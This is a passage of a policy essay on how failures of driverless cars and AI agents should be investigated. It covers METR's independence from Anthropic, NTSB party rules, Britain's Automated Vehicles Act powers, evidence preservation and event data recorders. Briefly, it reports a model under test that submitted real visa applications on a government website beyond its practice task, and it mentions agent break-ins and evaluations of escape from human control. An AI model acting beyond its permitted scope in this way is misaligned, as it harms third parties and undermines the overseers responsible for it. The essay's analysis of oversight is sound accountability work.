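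The assessment raises problems in other rows of the table too. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there's no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the company being assessed had still changed the scope. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had an unconflicted colleague review that person's work. This was a reasonable remedy, though a rule against such talks during an assessment would have been better.

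Anthropic has also given six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This lets the evaluators find things that nobody thought to show them. But they also depend on the company they are evaluating for desks and laptops, which fits poorly with Anthropic's own condition about operational dependence.

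METR openly acknowledges how much it relies on companies' goodwill. Earlier in 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether AI agents inside those companies could escape human control. No company could veto the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and the public would not have known it had taken part. METR also set a high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected judgement calls of this kind, which is a concern even though leaving out weak claims is ordinary care.

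Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The essay responds to Amodei's proposal to give evaluators such as METR employee-like access, which he compared to the access of supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It also receives free tokens worth a lot of money.

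Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This is the weakest part of the case, since Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone gave the money intending it for METR. But it does show a gap in METR's stated ban, which covers donations from AI company employees and doesn't mention investors.

The point about revocable access is much harder to answer, and METR largely accepts it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states plainly that METR has not meant to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. METR's reports are best read as expert testimony from people who saw the evidence. That testimony can be very good, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to invite METR.

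In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have liked fewer cuts but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. That would let a second reader, one Anthropic didn't choose, examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

### The regulator

A regulator has legal powers that no evaluator has, and it already knows the product. If it finds a danger, it can order a recall or withdraw a permit the same day. When vehicles or aircraft with a suspected fault are still in service, this speed may matter more than any doubt about the regulator's independence.

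A regulator's independence is most in doubt when it also certified the system. To approve a system, officials have to accept assumptions, for example that a human will notice a failure and respond within a few seconds. If the system then fails because an assumption was wrong, the same officials would have to find that their own approval contributed to any deaths. Even people acting in good faith tend to interpret new evidence through the assumptions they started with.

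The Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm this can do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017. On 29 October 2018 one crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after automated software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA reminded pilots how to counteract this. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and on 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight of Boeing had been grossly insufficient.

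The NTSB had played no part in the certification, so it was freer to question the approval. In September 2019 it told the FAA that the safety assessment had relied on unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would react to several alarms at once, and recommended changes to how the agency assesses designs.

How serious the conflict is depends on what the regulator approved. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so when NHTSA investigates Waymo it isn't reviewing its own permission. California's agencies do issue permits for driverless cars, and one of them, the Public Utilities Commission, had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service less than two months before the 2023 crash. California still suspended Cruise within weeks, but a different agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, made that decision. Splitting approval between two agencies may have made it easier for one of them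 to act.

A regulator looking for a breach or a defect may also find nothing to report when a company followed every rule, even if the rules were the problem.

### A permanent board and the companies it lets in

A permanent board has its own staff, its own budget and no approvals of its own to defend. The NTSB does well on most of the table. Congress funds it, and it decides its own scope within the law and publishes its own reports. By statute, a president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Despite this protection, the White House removed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without publicly giving a reason, and Brown sued.

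The NTSB is weakest on the last row of the table, because it can't keep specialists in every aircraft, ship and driving system. It gets the missing expertise through the party system. A party is an organisation that the NTSB admits to an investigation because its people, products or activities were involved and it can supply technical expertise. A manufacturer, an airline and a pilots' union might all be parties to the same case. In aviation, only the FAA has a right to take part without an invitation.

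The parties' specialists help establish the facts in working groups on subjects such as engines or recorded data, each led by an NTSB investigator. The board's rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with claims, so victims' families cannot join the groups. Parties may not release information from the investigation without permission. Once the facts are established, they can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

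The obvious objection is that this lets a company help investigate a failure it may have caused. The NTSB asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to study its methods. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), concluded that the party system creates an inherent conflict of interest for companies likely to face lawsuits over the same crash. A manufacturer learns early what the evidence shows and can steer a working group towards explanations that suit it. RAND recommended that the board rely more on outside experts, such as those at universities and NASA.

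The system's defenders reply that often nobody outside the manufacturer understands the machine. Its engineers may be the only people who can explain what each field in a data file means. The parties also check one another, since an airline has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots, as the manufacturer does if the airline blames the aircraft.

That second defence is weaker for driverless cars. Waymo both develops and deploys the driving system, so one party fills roles that several organisations would divide among themselves after an air crash. The carmaker can provide some balance, but it knows little about why the software made the car move off. An investigator of an AI agent would face much the same problem if the developer also deployed it. The answer in both cases is probably to keep the developer as a party and add outside specialists with the same access, which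 is close to what RAND proposed.

The NTSB also enforces its rules. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. Within days Tesla, a party to the investigation, published details from the car's logs, including that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel and that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. On 12 April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety.

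The preliminary report that June showed why the board has this rule. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute, the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel three times, for 34 seconds in total, and in the last three seconds it had sped up. Tesla's statements had been accurate but incomplete, and they left readers with the impression that Huang had ignored the car's alarms until the crash. The board eventually found that the probable cause included both Autopilot steering towards the barrier and Huang's distraction, likely by a game on his phone.

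Removing a company as a party to an investigation punishes it, but also deprives investigators of their best-informed helpers. The NTSB has since used a milder penalty. In June 2024, after Boeing employees talked to reporters about the investigation of a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information but let it remain a party.

### Britain's inspectors

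Britain is trying to give investigators the independence of a permanent board while keeping them inside a government department. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport will appoint inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, who will be civil servants. The minister who took the bill through the House of Lords explained in a letter, *Automated Vehicles Bill 2nd Reading* (Davies, 2023), that the inspectors would be "ultimately answerable" to the Secretary of State, but that the law would protect their investigations and findings from interference. Britain's air, marine and rail investigators already work this way.

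The arrangement has mixed results on the tests in the table. Pay and scope look sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes a remit covering any incident on a British road that involved an authorised vehicle and caused damage or could have, whether or not the vehicle seems to be at fault. The inspectors can also appoint an outside specialist when they lack a skill. But the same minister is responsible for authorising the vehicles, and the department's Vehicle Certification Agency will do that work. An inspector who finds that the agency approved an unsafe car will be criticising another part of the department that employs them.

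The main protection is that the separate regulator in charge of sanctions will not be able to obtain evidence from the inspectors. This stops evidence from a no-blame investigation being used in an enforcement case, but does less to protect inspectors from pressure from above. The rules on dismissal and publication matter more for that. Davies wrote that inspectors must report their findings to the Secretary of State, and that regulations "may" provide for publication. The department intends inspectors to publish reports, but a firm duty to publish would be safer, because an inspector's best defence against a minister who dislikes a finding is that the public will see it anyway.

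The department also asked whether someone should review the inspectors' decisions, and gave the body that inspects police forces as an example. Inspectors will have strong powers, so some review makes sense, but a reviewer who can interfere during an investigation could also be used to put pressure on them. Reviewing cases after they close would avoid most of that risk.

Britain has a detailed design for the inspectorate but no inspectors yet. The call for evidence ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, and in June the Welsh Government still listed the responses as under review. According to Highways News' *Self-driving vehicles*, the government planned a further consultation on the drafted rules for the second half of 2026, but it appears not to have begun by early December. A different consultation opened in June, but it concerns how safely the vehicles must drive (*New consultation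 on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

### A board for AI

People have proposed a similar body for software for about a decade. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2016 for independent oversight of algorithms, including retrospective analysis of failures, and later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The recent break-ins by AI agents have made the idea more urgent. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of the break-ins produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. It wants the law to require independent investigations. These wouldn't need a new agency, since a regulator could appoint an investigator for each case, but a permanent board would retain experience from earlier cases.

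Few researchers can analyse a frontier model's behaviour, and AI companies pay them very well, so sceptics doubt that a government could hire them. But UK AISI already employs people who test these models, and a board could use the party system to bring the developer's engineers into the investigation. A capable outsider with the same access as those engineers may also start less far behind than in aviation, because even the engineers can't simply look up why a model chose an action.

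Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, roughly half a year for one person. At that rate, 20 investigators could complete about 35 projects a year. Investigating an incident would take more work than assessing a willing company, because investigators have to secure evidence, repeat runs and deal with disputes. If it took five times as much, the same 20 people could still handle about seven cases a year. Running the models would add to the cost, and a board that relied on free tokens would share one of METR's weaknesses.

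A new board would also overlap with police, regulators and safety institutes, all of which might want the same logs from the same company. For driverless cars, Britain's transport officials sensibly expect inspectors to collect their own evidence but not to request data that another regulator already has. Safety investigators can then receive information without sending it back to those who impose penalties.

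The United States has already tried something close to this in cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Officials and industry experts, some from companies such as Google, served on it part-time. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated with its review of a Chinese intrusion into the company's email systems. In April 2024, the board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

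The board's scope was less secure. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies through compromised software. It studied a different flaw first and never reviewed SolarWinds, as ProPublica reported in 2024. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board's. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, at the time.

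Congress had not written the board into law, so ending its work took only a memo. An AI board created by executive order would be just as easy to shut down, and it would probably investigate some of the most valuable companies in the country. A statute with fixed terms, its own budget and a duty to publish would make the board harder to shut down, though Brown's removal from the NTSB suggests even a statute may not be enough.

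## What investigators can compel, and how secrets and witnesses are protected

An investigator can get a developer's evidence by using a statutory power, by relying on a condition of the developer's operating permit, or by asking for it. The differences matter most when the developer refuses. Defying a statutory demand can lead to a court order or prosecution, and breaching a permit condition can get the developer's vehicles taken off the road. Turning down a voluntary request usually has no legal consequence, and the public may never hear about it.

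### Britain's powers, step by step

Part 3, Chapter 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out what a safety investigator may do to get evidence about a self-driving vehicle. None of it is in force yet. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, from the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

The powers cover vehicles that the government has authorised, even if they have since lost their authorisation, so a company could not end an investigation by giving up its authorisation. They do not cover a trial vehicle that was never authorised, even if it carries passengers under a permit. Permits have been available since 15 May 2026, but the government has not begun authorising vehicles. The inspectors' powers would therefore not cover a driverless taxi that crashed in London today, even if ministers had already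 brought those powers into force.

An inspector will be able to require any person to hand over information, items or material. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a vehicle and the data it collected around the time of an incident. The inspector can also order someone not to access, disturb, move or alter a particular thing. This second power may be more useful than the power to demand documents, because an inspector could use it on the first day to stop an automatic deletion. The order would need careful wording, since freezing the software on every car would also block a safety fix.

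Inspectors' power to question people is less complete. They can talk to anyone who is willing and, unless ministers make exceptions, can insist on interviewing a witness before the police do, even if the witness is a suspect. But according to the explanatory notes, later regulations may add compulsory interviews and written questions. Until then, an engineer may be able to refuse to explain a decision.

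Inspectors can enter and search premises, operate the computers there, and copy any information stored on those computers or accessible from them. Remote access matters because a developer's logs are seldom in the same building as its engineers, and a computer in London may open a data store in another country. Inspectors can also bring technicians and require anyone on the premises to explain what the inspectors find.

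Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter. A justice of the peace must be satisfied, on sworn evidence, that the search is necessary, and the warrant usually allows one visit at a reasonable hour within a month. Inspectors can enter without a warrant if the matter is urgent and waiting would undermine the investigation. They may use reasonable force only when a police constable accompanies them, and never to make someone answer a question.

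Inspectors may seize something only if copying it would not be enough. A cracked sensor has to go to a laboratory, but a copy of a log file is usually as good as the original and lets the company keep working. The owner can ask for a receipt and for copies of any documents taken. The inspector can keep an item for as long as the investigation needs it.

Anyone who intentionally obstructs an inspector, or ignores a demand without a reasonable excuse, commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. So does anyone who knowingly or recklessly answers a demand with a statement that is false or misleading in an important respect. A manager who assured an inspector that a set of logs was complete, without having checked, could therefore be prosecuted if some were missing.

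The Act also makes it a crime, with the same maximum sentence, for inspectors to pass the evidence to someone else without authority or use it for another purpose. The explanatory notes name the police as a body inspectors cannot share it with. However, ministers can make regulations that authorise disclosure or decide whether courts may admit the evidence. Witnesses and companies will not know how strong the protection is until they see those regulations.

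Under section 95, which is already in force, a company that answers a lawful demand does not breach a duty of confidence, so it can't refuse by citing a non-disclosure agreement with a supplier. But the Act does not override data protection law or legal privilege.

### American and European powers

| Investigator | What it can demand | Can it enter premises? | If the company refuses | Usable now? |
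|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK inspectors | Any information, items or material the investigation needs | Yes, normally with a warrant | Prosecution, or a search | No |
| NTSB | Witnesses and evidence, by subpoena | Yes, at accident sites and related facilities | A federal court order, then punishment for contempt | Yes |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | Yes, including without notice | Penalties under national law; limits on selling the product | Hardly at all for high-risk AI until December 2027 |
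| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to general-purpose models | Not under the AI Act's rules on models | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes |

An NTSB subpoena is a formal order to testify or produce evidence. If a company ignores it, the board has to ask a federal court to enforce it, which gives the company time to argue. The company can be punished for contempt only if it then defies the court. In Britain, the refusal itself will be a crime, but prosecuting a manager doesn't produce the missing file, so the inspector may still have to collect it.

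Investigators can't compel a company to produce a record that doesn't exist. In March 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to two senators about the panel that had blown out of a Boeing 737 MAX two months earlier. Boeing had told the board that it could not find any record of who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory, and that the security video had been overwritten. The board had all the legal authority it needed to demand this evidence, but it was too late to obtain it.

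In the EU, the powers to compel evidence belong to regulators, so their findings can lead to penalties. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, can demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk AI system. They can see its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. This limit is reasonable for routine checks, but an investigator who urgently needs to explain a death might not want to exhaust other tests first.

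The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the model complies or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. An organisation like METR could therefore examine a model with legal backing, and the developer could not end the work at will. The office could fine a developer that refused access, but a developer might accept the fine to protect a large enough secret.

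Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the split between national authorities and the AI Office makes it harder to determine who is responsible for an AI agent, and could delay action. If a Spanish bank built an agent on an American company's model and the agent emptied customers' accounts, a national authority might have to ask the bank about the agent while the AI Office asked the developer about the model, and neither would start with the whole record.

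### Permits and voluntary agreements

Permit conditions give the authorities a simpler way to get evidence. Under the part of the British Act already in force, ministers can require a company to collect and share information as a condition of its driverless-taxi permit. Fines for breaching such a condition are not yet available, but ministers can suspend or withdraw the permit if regulations list the breach as a ground for doing so.

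Ministers will eventually be able to suspend a vehicle's authorisation if they suspect that the company responsible has broken a requirement, such as one to share data, while they find out whether it has. In urgent cases they will be able to do so before hearing the company's side, and the company can then appeal to a tribunal.

The threat of suspension is quick and powerful, as Cruise's experience in California showed. But suspending a whole fleet over one missing file may harm passengers more than the company. Another problem is that the certifier holds this power, and the investigation may need to examine the certifier's own decisions. British law makes it an offence for recipients to use permit data for a purpose other than the one they obtained it for, unless the law authorises the new use. A well-drafted permit would therefore name safety investigators as recipients from the start.

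AI developers have no such permit to lose. The American government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, but it used an export-control order to do so (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic, which couldn't sort its users by nationality, withdrew them for everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. Such an order doesn't entitle an investigator to a model's logs.

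American investigators of AI agents therefore depend mostly on developers agreeing to cooperate. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the practices that federal agencies published days later were voluntary. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law to enforce the demand.

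LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that governments need the ability to investigate serious incidents. A signed agreement with a company gives an outside investigator some legal protection, because the company may be in breach of contract if it withholds evidence. But a small non-profit can rarely afford to sue an AI company, and compensation would be a poor substitute for the evidence.

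### The gap in state AI laws

A reporting law can give an investigator little more to work with than a voluntary arrangement does. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

The two omissions make each other worse. SB 53 does not require a developer to suspend routine deletion of its logs during the 15 days it normally has to report an incident, or to keep the version of the model involved. If the logs expire after 30 days and state officials take until week six to decide they need more information, the developer may have obeyed the law throughout, but nobody would be able to explain the event it reported.

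California's attorney general can subpoena records when investigating a suspected breach of state law. But a developer that reports a dangerous event accurately and on time gives the attorney general no reason to suspect a breach. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which may find weak practices across a company without examining any particular incident.

GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. Governments have mostly left this out. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam to see what they require when someone has to stop a system. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop, and none fully explained what evidence must be preserved. The cheapest fix would be to require developers to preserve evidence from when they learn of an event, whether or not it turns out to be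 reportable. Most of the cost would be storage, which is small compared with the cost of an investigation that can't find a cause.

### What developers object to

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and an investigator who dismisses those reasons will get less cooperation. Investigators can usually address developers' concerns and still get the evidence.

#### Trade secrets and model weights

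Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so developers are right not to give investigators a copy. Investigators rarely need one, because the developer can load the preserved version on its own secure machines and let them run tests there and take the results with them.

How much access an investigator needs depends on the question. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access covers only deployment logs and settings, which will often show what an agent did and what it had permission to do. White-box access covers the model's internals and training records, and an investigator may need it if the cause could lie in training. Asking for it on the first day risks a long argument that may be unnecessary.

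If the developer's staff can watch every search during supervised access, they learn what the investigator suspects and can prepare their answers. It is better to give the investigator a private workspace and let the developer check only what the investigator takes out of it.

American law has a sensible rule for publishing trade secrets. The NTSB can publish one when this is necessary to protect health and safety. It normally has to notify the company first and let it comment, but the company can't veto publication. The AI industry's stated position leaves room for something similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from a body founded by leading developers, calls for timely notification to "the right sets of actors", which could include an investigator with a duty of confidence.

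#### Users' privacy

An AI agent's activity log may contain a customer's emails, medical questions and passwords, and a driverless car's cameras film people who never agreed to it. Investigators can address most of these privacy problems by requesting the material in stages. They might start with times, model versions and the tools the agent used. Next they could read the relevant exchanges with names replaced by a consistent label for each person, so they can still follow one person through the record. They would read the original text only where a finding depended on it.

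The developer will probably do the redacting, and it could black out embarrassing passages along with private ones. An independent reviewer can check a random sample against the originals. If one redaction in twenty were improper, a reviewer who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That should discourage a company from making many improper redactions.

#### Legal privilege

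Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer because people need frank legal advice, and investigators should not expect to read that advice. This becomes a problem when a company runs its whole internal review through its lawyers, so that the engineers' analysis of the failure becomes part of the legal advice.

Even then, privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A log does not become privileged just because someone sends it to a lawyer, and an engineer who has spoken to the company's lawyers can still tell an investigator what happened. The investigator should ask for the raw records, interview the engineers directly and request a list of every document withheld and the reason for each.

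Companies could also waive privilege, but American law makes this risky. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that once a company gives privileged documents to a government investigator, it can no longer withhold them from people suing it. A refusal to waive is therefore not in itself evidence that the company has something to hide.

#### Fear of lawsuits

Federal law bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. This lets the board publish a probable cause without deciding who wins in court, and gives companies a little less reason to dispute the report's wording.

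The protection covers the board's own report, which contains the probable cause. The board's rules distinguish it from the factual reports that investigators write, which courts can admit. The bar applies only to suits for damages, so it doesn't stop a prosecutor or a regulator from using the board's findings. Injured people can also demand the same logs directly from the company, and their lawyers can use the published report to decide what to request. These limits are sensible because victims keep access to the facts while the board's opinion is kept out of their suits.

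Private investigators of AI systems have no equivalent protection. If METR concludes that a developer's carelessness caused an attack, a victim's lawyer can try to use the report, and a court can order METR to hand over its notes. A contract between METR and the developer cannot bind the victim or the court. Only legislation could fix this, and it should copy both the American rule and its limits. Britain has not yet decided how its own inspectors' reports may be used in court, because the Act leaves that to future regulations.

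### Why witnesses need protection

Logs can show that a warning appeared on a screen, but they seldom show why the person who saw it did nothing. An investigator usually needs a witness to reveal, for example, that a manager had told staff to ignore such warnings, and that witness may risk being fired, prosecuted or both.

After a jet crashed at Britain's Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed eleven people, Sussex Police sought the statements that the pilot had given to air accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court refused because it thought disclosure would deter future witnesses from speaking candidly, but it let the police have film recorded on board. The distinction is useful because the prospect of disclosure may lead a witness to leave things out but doesn't change what a camera records.

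Homendy faced the same problem in the Boeing case. The board wanted the names of the workers who might have handled the panel, but she came to fear that attention on individual workers would discourage others from talking. She told the senators she had instructed her staff to protect the identities of those who came forward.

Employees of AI developers also take a risk when they talk to outsiders, because they can break a legitimate company rule about sensitive information even when talking to a legitimate evaluator. Employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an investigator will probably say less. Companies and investigators can remove much of that doubt by writing the rules down beforehand.

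California's SB 53 prohibits policies that stop covered employees from disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is endangering the public or breaking the Act, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Covered employees are those whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee protections as a difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

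Britain's Act makes it a crime for an inspector to leak a witness's evidence, but its Chapter 2 does not forbid employers from punishing the witness, who would have to rely on general employment law. Investigators' staff may also need protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes an earlier version of a bill on AI auditors that would have stopped auditing firms from silencing or punishing employees who reported their firm's misconduct.

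### What a voluntary agreement should contain

Until the law changes, most outside investigators of AI agents will have only the powers they negotiate. They have the most influence before they sign, when the company still wants the credibility of an independent report. An agreement should contain at least these clauses:

1. The company preserves the relevant logs, model versions and settings from the day the investigator first asks, suspends automatic deletion, and lists anything it has already lost.
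2. The investigator sets the scope and can extend it to related events. The company may object in writing but can't remove a question.
3. The investigator gets grey-box access from the start, and white-box access on giving reasons. Model weights stay on the company's machines, and the investigator works there without staff watching.
4. Employees may speak to the investigator privately, without a manager or company lawyer present. The company releases them from confidentiality duties for this purpose, states in writing what they may share, and promises not to punish anyone for taking part in good faith.
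5. The company redacts personal data in stages, and an independent reviewer checks a sample.
6. The company lists every document it withholds as privileged and does not withhold the underlying facts.
7. The company can request cuts to the report only on listed grounds, such as security or trade secrets, and within a fixed period, perhaps 14 days. A neutral person whom both sides have chosen in advance settles disputes. The report marks each cut and states whether a conclusion depends on the missing material.
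8. The investigator publishes the report whether or not the company agrees with it, and can warn the authorities at any time about an urgent danger.
9. If another party demands the investigator's notes in a lawsuit, the investigator tells the company promptly so that it can object in court. The agreement does not promise a secrecy that a court could override.
10. If the company ends access early, the investigator keeps the evidence already collected and can publish the date, the company's stated reason and the questions still open.

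## What records a system must keep

A right to see the logs helps an investigator only if the system recorded something useful. A good record lets the investigator answer the same five questions about a car, a robot or an AI agent. The vehicle column below draws partly on what Arnold and Perren think an investigator should establish after a crash.

| Question | Record in a vehicle | Record for an AI agent |
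|---|---|---|
| Was the automation engaged? | Each change of mode, with the time and who or what made it | Start and end of each run, who started it, and which steps a person took or approved |
| What did it perceive? | Detected objects with their positions and speeds; camera images | Everything the model received: instructions, files, web pages, tool results |
| What did it decide? | Planned path; steering and braking commands | Written reasoning, tool calls and final outputs |
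| What did it tell the human? | Warnings and requests to take over | Messages, alerts and requests for approval |
| Which version was running? | Software version and settings | Model version, settings, standing instructions and surrounding software |

Systems need to record what they perceived separately from what they decided, because errors in perception and errors in decision need different repairs. A record of speed and braking would have shown Cruise's car pulling over with the pedestrian underneath, but not that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

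### Event data recorders

An event data recorder stores data from the moments around a crash, usually in the module that controls a car's airbags. About 99.5% of American passenger vehicles from model year 2021 have one. The federal rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets out what a recorder must store but doesn't require carmakers to fit one.

NHTSA wrote the rule in 2006 for human-driven cars. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) states that the rule's main purpose is to help investigators understand how a vehicle was moving just before a serious crash, using data such as speed, braking and throttle position. If a driver says she braked hard, the recorded data can show whether she did. The data may not show whether she or the software was in control, because the rule doesn't require any data about automation.

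The recorder also needs a physical trigger, such as a strong enough impact or an airbag deploying. The Waymo car that drove past a school bus in Austin would not have triggered the recorder.

Even for ordinary crashes, the required record covers only five seconds, with two readings a second. At 70 mph, a car travels about 50 feet between readings. NHTSA's research found that five seconds often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections or when a car left the road. In December 2024 the agency raised the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Carmakers asked for more time to comply, and NHTSA agreed in May 2026. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must meet the new requirement from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

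The carmakers argued, in part, that storing more data might require a larger power reserve. A recorder holds the latest data in temporary memory and has to save it after the crash, when the car's electrical system may have failed. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory. Either way, a recorder could meet the new standard in full and still not show whether the automation was steering.

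### What Ford's cars recorded

The two fatal Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024 show how much required records can leave out. Both cars had event data recorders that stored everything Part 563 requires. But according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), investigators got nearly all their information about the automation from other modules and data transmissions that Ford had set up voluntarily.

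In San Antonio, the main module for BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, did not record the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the module had not recorded. One stream of data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact. Other sources showed that the driver received two warnings to watch the road in the last 30 seconds, and looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds.

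In Philadelphia the module worked, but Ford had designed it to save only the last two seconds of data before a crash. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. Investigators wanted to know how that car had moved relative to the Ford, because a car that swerves away can reveal an obstacle very late. Two seconds of data was too little to show this, and the camera images had very low resolution.

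Reading the data required Ford's help and a special tool from one of its suppliers. Without them, neither the NTSB nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Unreadable data is a worse problem than a short recording, because a police officer who can't read the data may reasonably treat the crash as an ordinary one and never call the NTSB.

### From H-17-37 to H-26-3

The NTSB had asked for better records nine years earlier. In 2016 a driver died in Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the board investigated. In 2017 it issued three linked recommendations:

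- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand what automated control systems did in a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make the data readily available to at least the NTSB and NHTSA.
- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and to make manufacturers report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the automation on.

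The department never produced the definition, so NHTSA had no benchmark to apply. In 2020 the board rated the response to all three unacceptable. NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reporting met part of H-17-40, but a manufacturer can't report data that the car never recorded. The government's regulatory agenda for autumn 2024 included a plan to consider adding automation data to Part 563, but NHTSA dropped that plan in 2025.

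On 31 March 2026 the board closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". Alongside H-26-2, on notifying manufacturers of crashes, it issued H-26-3 to replace the recording requests. As the NTSB set out in its letter to NHTSA, H-26-3 asks the agency to amend Part 563 so that all new passenger vehicles capable of Level 2 automation record at least:

- system availability;
- engagement and activation denial;
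- driver alerts;
- system faults for automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning, driver monitoring, lane departure prevention, lane centring, partial automation and any other systems deemed necessary.

NHTSA could act on H-26-3 more easily than on its predecessors, because the board has now listed the basic data to record itself. Those data would show whether the automation was on and what information it gave the driver. The list doesn't include detected objects, steering commands or the software version, although NHTSA could add them. H-26-3 doesn't cover driverless taxis. It also omits the 2017 request to make the data readily available to investigators, which seems a mistake after the trouble with Ford's modules.

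The technology already exists. The NTSB points out that since July 2024 all new passenger cars in the European Union have had to carry recorders that also capture the state of accident-avoidance systems, including automatic lane steering. American rules may still take many years. In 2015 Congress ordered the work that led to the 20-second rule, and some vehicles won't have to comply until 2033.

### The UN's storage system for automated driving

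The United Nations' vehicle rules instead use a second system alongside the event data recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work to specify this system's data, both for monitoring safety in service and for investigating incidents.

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that vehicles approved under the regulation must carry the storage system. UN regulations of this type bind only the countries that apply them, which do not include the United States.

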